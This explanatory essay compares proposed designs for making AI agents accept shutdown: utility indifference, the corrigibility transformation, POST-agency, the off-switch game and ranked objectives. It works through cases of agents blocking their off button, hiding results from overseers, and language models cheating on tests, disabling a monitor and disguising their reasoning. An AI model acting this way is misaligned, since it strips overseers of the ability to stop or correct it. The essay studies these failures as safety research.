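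Holtman advises overseers to watch for an agent that moves to block the button, and to make sure they can always reach the button first. If the agent's model predicts that they always will, the agent has no reason to try. Testers can also search the agent's plans for steps that would make sense only if the overseers had pushed the button and it hadn't worked, such as reinforcing the doors or buying a second power supply.

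## Choosing a repair and counting its cost

Some repairs leave the agent acting as if it believes something false about the button, and try to limit the harm this does. Others give the agent accurate probabilities and a different reason to obey, which brings back risks that indifference avoids.

### Keeping a share of the shutdown utility

People keep rediscovering the compensation term. In a recent online discussion, a commenter imagined Bob walking to Tower Bridge, where he will earn £1 for every minute left until midnight. If Alice presses a button, Bob has to go to St Paul's Cathedral instead. When she presses it, a device calculates both travel times from where he is and adjusts his pay so that he expects to earn the same as before. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets £10 extra.

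This is utility indifference with a known correction for managing the news. The device uses Bob's position and the traffic at the time of the press, so he gains nothing by arranging for Alice to press whenever he gets stuck. As in the random-event design, he acts as if a press has its true probability but no effect. The commenter thought this fully solved the narrow problem of switching goals without giving Bob a reason to control the switch, but noted that Bob won't accept any delay to take a route that passes near both places. Suppose this detour adds one minute to his trip if Alice doesn't press and saves ten if she does. With a 0.305 chance of a press, Bob won't take the detour even though it saves an average of 3.05 − 0.695, or about 2.4 minutes.

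A small change suggested by Armstrong and O'Rourke could give him a reason to. Their adjusted term subtracts only 1 − ε times what the agent expects under the shutdown utility, where ε is a small positive number. They had a different purpose in mind. An agent with exact compensation loses nothing by deleting its own compensation term, and they wanted to make the term more stable. They thought the agent would probably behave as before, but they were considering a switch at a set time. If the agent can influence the button, the cancellation leaves a remainder:

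E[U; a1] = E[U_N | unpressed; a1] + ε × P(pressed; a1) × E[U_S | pressed; a1]

The zero point of U_S now matters, although it used to cancel out. Suppose ε is 0.1 and Bob is 30 minutes from the cathedral at 8 p.m. After a press he would arrive with 210 minutes left, so he would keep £21 of cathedral money on top of his compensation. Being ten minutes closer would add only £1, so he has a much stronger reason to get the button pressed than to prepare for a press. Designers can remove the incentive to get it pressed by scoring a clean stop as zero and any damage as negative.

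They then have the opposite problem. The agent on the building site can give up 1 unit of utility to avoid 50 units of damage in an unprepared stop. With ε at 0.1, the remainder is −0.1 × 0.305 × 50 = −1.525 if it does nothing, so it now has a reason to prepare. But it can also remove the remainder by preventing the press. If blocking the button lowers its utility by 0.5, and the press is unrelated to how the work is going, its options score −1.525 for doing nothing, −1 for preparing and −0.5 for blocking, so it blocks the button.

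A larger ε doesn't help, because it makes preparing and blocking more attractive by the same amount. The size of ε determines whether the agent responds to a coming shutdown, but its choice between preparing and blocking depends on how much utility it must give up to do each. The repair therefore works only where blocking requires giving up more utility than preparing does. If some damage remains even after the agent prepares, it still has some reason to block the press.

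The conditional design does partly better on the other tests. With the same ε, it values the button bet at 1 − 30.5 = −29.5 and refuses it, provided U_S counts the loss. But it would still risk up to about 33 to win 1, while an ordinary maximizer would stop at about 2.3. It values the fault test at 4.3 + 2.7 = 7, so it still would not give up 10 to run it. It also still gains by concealing good results that would worry its overseers, because the motive to do so comes from the first term. Recalculating the bonus when the button is pressed, as Bob's device does, would fix the problems with the fault test and concealment, leaving ε to deal only with the neglect of shutdown.

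### Letting the agent refuse, then rewarding it for accepting

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts by giving the agent the power to refuse a shutdown. The construction treats shutdown as one kind of update to an agent's goal, and works as follows:

1. Every action comes in two versions. One refuses any update that arrives through an approved channel during the action, and the other accepts it. Refusing costs nothing.
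2. A predictor estimates how much each action would achieve under the original goal if the agent refused updates.
3. The agent's reward for an action is the estimate for the *refusing* version, whichever version it chooses, plus a small bonus for choosing the accepting version.
4. The agent gets this reward when it chooses, before the action takes effect, and cares about no later reward.

The coffee robot shows why this works. Suppose the bonus is 0.1.

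| | Original goal, refusing | Original goal, accepting | New goal, refusing | New goal, accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.1 |
| Unplug the button | 9 | 8.1 | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, a robot that has to accept shutdown will unplug its button, but one that can refuse has no need to. The new goal keeps that ranking of unplugging the button and leaving it connected, and adds a bonus that favours accepting shutdown. The robot gets the bonus whether or not a shutdown request arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one.

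Hudson proves that this works for nearly any goal, except those that value the agent's own goal for its own sake. The agent also lets people interrupt it partway through an action, and has no motive to tamper with its goal. The proofs assume that outcomes depend on the agent's actions and not on which goal it has.

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would be the same if its goal were guaranteed to survive every approved update. By definition, then, the agent scores its actions as if no update will take effect. Any agent with such a goal has to choose the long project over the short one, even after an alarm. It values a bet that no shutdown will take effect at +1, when the true value is −304.3. It refuses the same bet on whether the overseers will *ask* for a shutdown, and it values the fault test at the full 30.

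This also qualifies Hudson's claim that the transformation doesn't reduce performance. The theorem compares performance only up to the first request. A second result, that no corrigible goal does better, measures performance as if updates never took effect. Neither includes work lost in a shutdown that the agent didn't prepare for.

This agent has no reason to give a warning that would only lead someone to press the off switch, unless its original goal values warnings. Hudson relies on the original goal to keep people informed and make stopping safe, and acknowledges that an agent may disable its shutdown mechanism as a side effect of other work. Step 2 also has a problem. During training, the agent has to refuse some updates so that the predictor can learn what happens next. The construction requires that refusing leave the agent no worse off, but if overseers respond to a refusal by cutting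 the power, the predictor will learn to predict that too, and the agent will have a reason to keep them from wanting to stop it.

An extended version lets the agent refuse updates to its helpers and successors as well. It also adds a penalty, larger than anything the agent could gain, for building any that won't accept updates. The designers have to specify which actions incur the penalty. Hudson suggests starting with any action that trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal, but the software that controls a crane might not fit that description.

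Hudson tested the idea in two small grid environments. In the first, an agent had to reach a goal past two kinds of tile that could trigger a shutdown. Only one kind was an approved way to shut the agent down. The transformed agent usually disabled the unapproved kind and accepted the other, while agents trained in other ways almost never did. In the second, agents picked fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update to their goal. The transformed agent stayed closest to the intended behaviour. Agents given a large reward for accepting updates did nearly as well, but they passed up ripe fruit to get updated.

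In a third experiment, Hudson gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. According to the prompt, a monitor would read their reasoning and, if it detected that they meant to cheat, shut them down before they could submit any code. Hudson compared an ordinary goal, the same goal with a way to disable the monitor, and the transformed goal.

| Average over three models | Ordinary goal | With a way to disable the monitor | Transformed goal |
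|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

Hudson only described the new goal in a prompt, so the large drop from 73.4 to 1 percent shows that these models can follow such a description, not that training would instil the goal. The models given the new goal also kept cheating although the monitor caught nearly every attempt, as would an agent that plans as if no shutdown will take effect. But models with the ordinary goal cheated just as often, so the experiment can't show that the new goal was the reason.

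### No preference between long and short lives

The designs so far assume that an agent can rank any two outcomes or call them equal. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) drops this assumption. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. Thornley wants agents that have preferences between trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. "Preference" here describes behaviour. An agent that prefers an option always chooses it, and an agent without a preference chooses at random.

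Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. If the coffee robot were indifferent between a short life with 2 cups and a long life with 10, a third cup in the short life would make it prefer that life and give it a reason to seek shutdown. If it lacks a preference, no number of extra cups will create one. To train agents that lack a preference, Thornley proposes lowering their reward when they repeatedly choose the same length of life, while keeping them from observing or remembering their earlier choices, so that the best they can do is choose at random.

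Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of the different lengths. It acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect the chance of shutdown at any moment. So this agent also has a false as-if belief, but about its own influence rather than about whether a shutdown will come.

With only two lengths, one ending in a press and one not, the result resembles the design that gives a press a fixed weight. If that weight is the true probability, 0.305, the long project scores 6.95 and the short one 8, so the agent correctly chooses the short one. It also prepares for a safe stop, and it refuses the button bet if its utility counts losses after a press. Exact indifference fails these tests. But an agent that ignores the current probabilities also ignores an alarm, and doesn't switch to the long project when no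 alarm sounds.

The agent chooses badly when its actions change the chance that the off switch is pressed. Suppose a building agent can work properly, earning 1 this week with a 10 percent chance of shutdown, or skip the inspections, earning 2 with a 90 percent chance. It earns another 10 if it isn't shut down. Working properly has an expected value of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and skipping inspections has one of 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3. But skipping earns 1 more whether or not the agent is shut down, so the agent skips the inspections.

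Defenders of the proposal accept this and argue that any agent that leaves its button alone will do something similar. Suppose the overseers are about to press the button. The agent can disable it, earning 1 and cutting the chance of shutdown to 10 percent, or keep working, earning 2 with a 90 percent chance of shutdown. These rewards and probabilities are the same as before, so if the agent judges only by them and keeps working here, it has to skip the inspections in the first case. Designers can still retrain it to dislike skipping inspections, since it won't resist, but they have to notice the problem first.

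Thorstad compares these agents to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off if he hasn't paid. In Thorstad's example, an agent collecting coins can press a button that extends the game from two steps to five. An agent with no preference between the two lengths chooses at random whether to press it, no matter how many coins the longer game offers. The potential loss of coins is hard to avoid, because an agent that wants the extra steps also has a reason to keep overseers from taking them away. The problem is at least limited to shutdowns. A car accident doesn't count as one, so the agent can still take care when it crosses the road.

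If the agent's expected utility for each length is an ordinary conditional expectation, it can also manage the news. In the coin example, if the coin pays out before any press, watching it scores 5 and building the arm scores 0.695 × 10 = 6.95. The agent also has a reason to conceal results again. In the example of the project worth 10 or 0, if it puts a fixed weight of 0.9 on no press and has nothing to gain after a press, it would give up as much as 3.6 to keep good results from overseers who would object to them.

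Hudson objects that the agent treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed. If its weights don't change after someone presses the off switch, it still gives a weight of 0.695 to a long life that may now have a one in a million chance, and it could spend its last moments preparing to carry on. One reader of the proposal also worried that the agent might relearn to resist shutdown as part of a general habit of removing obstacles, since people can get in its way without shortening its life.

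### Accurate beliefs and an uncertain goal

An agent with accurate probabilities may still have a reason to obey, because the overseers may know something it doesn't. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this as the off-switch game, in which a robot can act at once, do nothing, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) lists the principles behind the game: the robot's only aim is to satisfy the human's preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from what the human does.

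Suppose that in the running example, a "fault" means that the plan does something the overseers don't want. The plan is worth 50 to them without a fault and −100 with one, and a press prevents both. The robot uses the true probabilities:

| Option | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.70 × 50 − 0.30 × 100 = 5 |
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Wait for the overseers | 0.665 × 50 − 0.03 × 100 = 30.25 |

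The robot waits. If the overseers press the off switch, the chance of a fault rises to 0.885 and carrying on is worth about −83, so the robot stops willingly.

This agent does well on all four tests. It refuses the bad bets, values information correctly and plans with its own forecasts. A jammed button would reduce the value of waiting to 5, so the agent would give up to 25.25 to repair it. It would also give up to 2.7 to help the overseers catch 99 percent of faults instead of 90 percent.

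This repair does not guarantee obedience. Let c be the chance that the overseers press the off switch when there is a fault, and f the chance that they press it when there isn't. Waiting is then worth 35 × (1 − f) − 30 × (1 − c), which is more than the 5 from carrying on regardless only if 30c > 35f. After a press, stopping beats carrying on under the same condition. The robot therefore defers only while it thinks a press is more than about 1.17 times as likely with a fault as without one, so it would disregard overseers it thought were pressing at random.

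Deference also fails if the robot is too sure that its plan is sound. With the original overseers, it waits only if it puts the chance of a fault above about 2.7 percent. Below that, it would lose more from the overseers' false alarms than it would gain from the faults they catch. Suppose it spends 10 on a test that finds and fixes every fault. Acting alone is then worth 40, but waiting is worth 37.5, because the overseers would still stop 5 percent of sound plans. The robot therefore ignores them, which is the right choice on its own evidence. But it would also ignore them if the plan would do some harm that its model of their preferences doesn't include.

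Benavoli and colleagues prove that the robot always stays under the supervision of a fully rational human. If the human's reasoning is limited, the robot has to represent its uncertainty about what the human wants, not just a single best guess. They also show that people can look irrational when they aren't. Someone choosing between two options they can't compare may choose differently each time, and a robot that treats these choices as mistakes will have less reason to defer.

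*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) reports a result by Garber and colleagues that, in games where neither side sees everything, giving the human more information can reduce the robot's incentive to wait, because the human learns something from the robot's waiting. Hudson raises a more basic objection, that the whole approach assumes the agent is already trying to satisfy human preferences, which nobody knows how to ensure.

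### Ranking shutdown above the task

Another way to keep accurate probabilities is to make obedience matter more than anything the task can offer. Nayebi gives the agent five separate scores, from the heaviest weight to the lightest:

1. **Deference.** The agent gets +1 for waiting for the human's decision, and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access.** It loses points for any change in the chance that the off switch will work.
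3. **Truthfulness.** It gets +1 if all its messages are true, and −1 otherwise.
4. **Caution.** It loses points for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals.
5. **The task.** This score has upper and lower limits.

The gaps between the weights are large enough that gains on the other goals can't make up for a loss on deference. Suppose the task score runs from −100 to 100 with a weight of 1, and the other weights are 430 for deference, 300 for switch access, 220 for truthfulness and 210 for caution. Acting without waiting loses 2 × 430 = 860 on deference. The most the agent could gain on truthfulness, caution and the task is 440 + 210 + 200 = 850, and it can't gain on switch access because waiting already leaves the switch alone. It therefore waits, however attractive the task. Nayebi proves that the agent still waits even in games where an ordinary maximizer would stop deferring.

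A real agent would have to learn these scores, and Nayebi gives an upper bound on its chance of failure that depends on how large its errors are. With the weights above, and if any harmful impact lowers the caution score by a full point, an agent could fail up to about 12 percent of the time when its total score is off by at most 0.1 and its planning falls short by at most 0.1. Wider gaps between the weights would lower this bound if the error stayed the same, but heavier weights also magnify any error in the safety scores.

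This agent passes the test of fit because it uses its own forecasts throughout. It refuses the button bet, although the limit on the task score means that a loss of 1,000 counts as only 100. It is weak on warnings because saying nothing counts as truthful. The agent can't lie about a project that would alarm its overseers, but it can keep quiet about it. The switch-access score also penalizes improving access to the switch as well as reducing it. Applied literally, it takes away 300 points for repairing a completely broken switch, which is more than the whole range of the task score. Because the agent waits for approval, it can work only as fast as people can review its plans.

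Benavoli and colleagues make the gap infinite. Ordinary utilities are Archimedean, meaning that enough small gains can outweigh any loss. They argue that an agent can be both useful and reliable about shutdown only if its designers drop this property. Whether the human prefers a shutdown depends on what the human has said, and once the human says "shut down", no amount of task utility should make evasion permissible. The task then matters only for choosing between actions that follow the shutdown instruction equally well.

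Giving one score infinite priority makes small probabilities dangerous. Suppose an agent fails to stop once in every thousand instructions, and the top-ranked score counts only such failures. With a 0.305 chance of an instruction, the chance of a failure is 0.000305, and the agent would sacrifice the entire task to reduce it to zero by making sure that nobody gives the instruction. If the score instead gives credit for each instruction obeyed, the agent will sacrifice the entire task to provoke one. This is the same problem as setting the value of a clean stop too low or too high, except that there is no limit on what the agent will give up. A ranking therefore also needs a rule against influencing the instruction. In Nayebi's list, the scores for switch access, truthfulness and caution serve this purpose.

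### Asking for less

Thorstad changes the problem instead of the agent. He asks for an agent that, in certain circumstances, shuts down on request and doesn't try to prevent such requests, and that otherwise pursues its goals competently. For arguments about existential risk, these are the circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He drops the ban on causing shutdown requests because an agent about to cause a catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it.

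If an agent is allowed to provoke a press, it doesn't need a false as-if belief to leave its button working. For the coffee robot, the value of a clean stop had to lie between 7.75 and 10.25, but the upper limit only keeps the robot from provoking a press. Without that limit, any value above 7.75 keeps the robot from unplugging the button, and designers can use accurate probabilities and leave out the compensation term. Alternatively, they can keep the bonus in the compensation term and drop the penalty, which is the same as setting ε to 1. The agent then has no reason to prevent a press, as long as stopping never has negative utility, and it cares fully about stopping well.

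The drawback is that the agent may want to stop. When stopping has a value of 20, the coffee robot reaches for its overseers' keyboards instead of delivering coffee. Designers could raise the value of stopping only in catastrophic circumstances, but the agent would then have a reason to create those circumstances. Lowering the value of carrying on in them is safer, and amounts to giving the agent some concern about catastrophes.

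Thorstad points out that a request to stop is evidence of danger, which suggests that a modest concern could be enough to make an agent stop. Suppose an agent gains 10 by continuing, with a one in ten thousand chance of causing a catastrophe worth −10,000 to it. The expected loss is 1, so it continues. If overseers are a thousand times as likely to send an urgent request when a catastrophe is coming, such a request raises the chance to about 9 percent and the expected loss to about 909, so the agent stops. Thorstad compares this to his dog, who often disobeys him but won't eat him. The example is a version of the off-switch game in which the possible loss is so much larger than the gain that the agent doesn't need to share most human preferences.

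The argument fails for an agent that gives catastrophes no weight, or that thinks its overseers' alarm gives it no information. Thorstad replies that those who expect such agents need to defend that assumption. That is fair in a debate about how likely a disaster is, but a designer who can't check what an agent cares about may want protection against such agents anyway.

Such a designer can limit the damage from indifference by applying it only in certain circumstances. Suppose 1 percent of presses, chosen independently of faults, are emergency stops with their own command, and the conditional design applies only to those. The agent then disregards an event whose probability is about 0.003 instead of 0.305. Its as-if probability of a fault is 0.298, close to the true 0.30, and it values the button bet at about −302. It would still bet 1,000 to 1 against an emergency stop and wouldn't prepare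 for one. Preparation matters most in an emergency, so designers would have to require it separately.

The agent would also have its ordinary reasons to avoid routine presses, and Thorstad's version permits it to do so. If the routine and emergency commands share a cable, an agent that disables the cable to avoid routine presses would also block emergency ones. If the agent decides when an emergency has begun, its obedience depends on the judgement that the overseers wanted to be able to overrule.

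### The designs compared

The table assumes that ε = 0.1 is added to the conditional design, that the agent with no preference between lengths has a fixed weight equal to the true chance of a press, and that the agent with an uncertain goal has overseers whose presses are informative.

| Design | Bets | Information | Warnings and the button | Fit with the world model | Main cost or new problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
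| Conditional | Accepts any odds against a press and misprices faults | Ignores alarms and undervalues fault tests | Hides successes that worry overseers; neglects the button's wiring | No press, and too few faults | Manages the news |
| Causal | Accepts any odds against a press | Ignores alarms but values fault tests | Neutral, unless overseers have a backup | No press, and no link between faults and the button | Plans for a button that fails to respond |
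| Random-event, or bonus recalculated at the press | Accepts any odds against an effective shutdown | Ignores alarms but values fault tests | Neutral, unless overseers have a backup | A press has no effect | Doesn't prepare to stop |
| Conditional with a share of U_S | Refuses the worst bets | Still undervalues fault tests | Still hides some successes | Gives a press too little weight | Blocks the button if that is cheaper than preparing |
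| Corrigibility transformation | Accepts any odds against an effective shutdown | Ignores alarms but values fault tests | Neutral, unless refusal has a cost | Updates have no effect | Needs a reliable predictor and practice at refusing |
| No preference between lengths | Mostly sound, if losses after a press count | Ignores alarms but prepares to stop | Can hide successes | Can't affect the chance of a press | Reckless about provoking a shutdown |
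| Uncertain goal | Sound | Sound | Informs overseers and repairs the button | Accurate | Stops deferring once it is confident |
| Ranked objectives | Sound within the task's limits | Sound within the task's limits | Doesn't lie, but may keep quiet or leave a switch broken | Accurate | Slow, and sensitive to errors in the top scores |
| Indifference to emergency stops only | Sound, except on emergencies | Sound, except on emergencies | May resist routine presses | Nearly accurate | Someone has to define an emergency |
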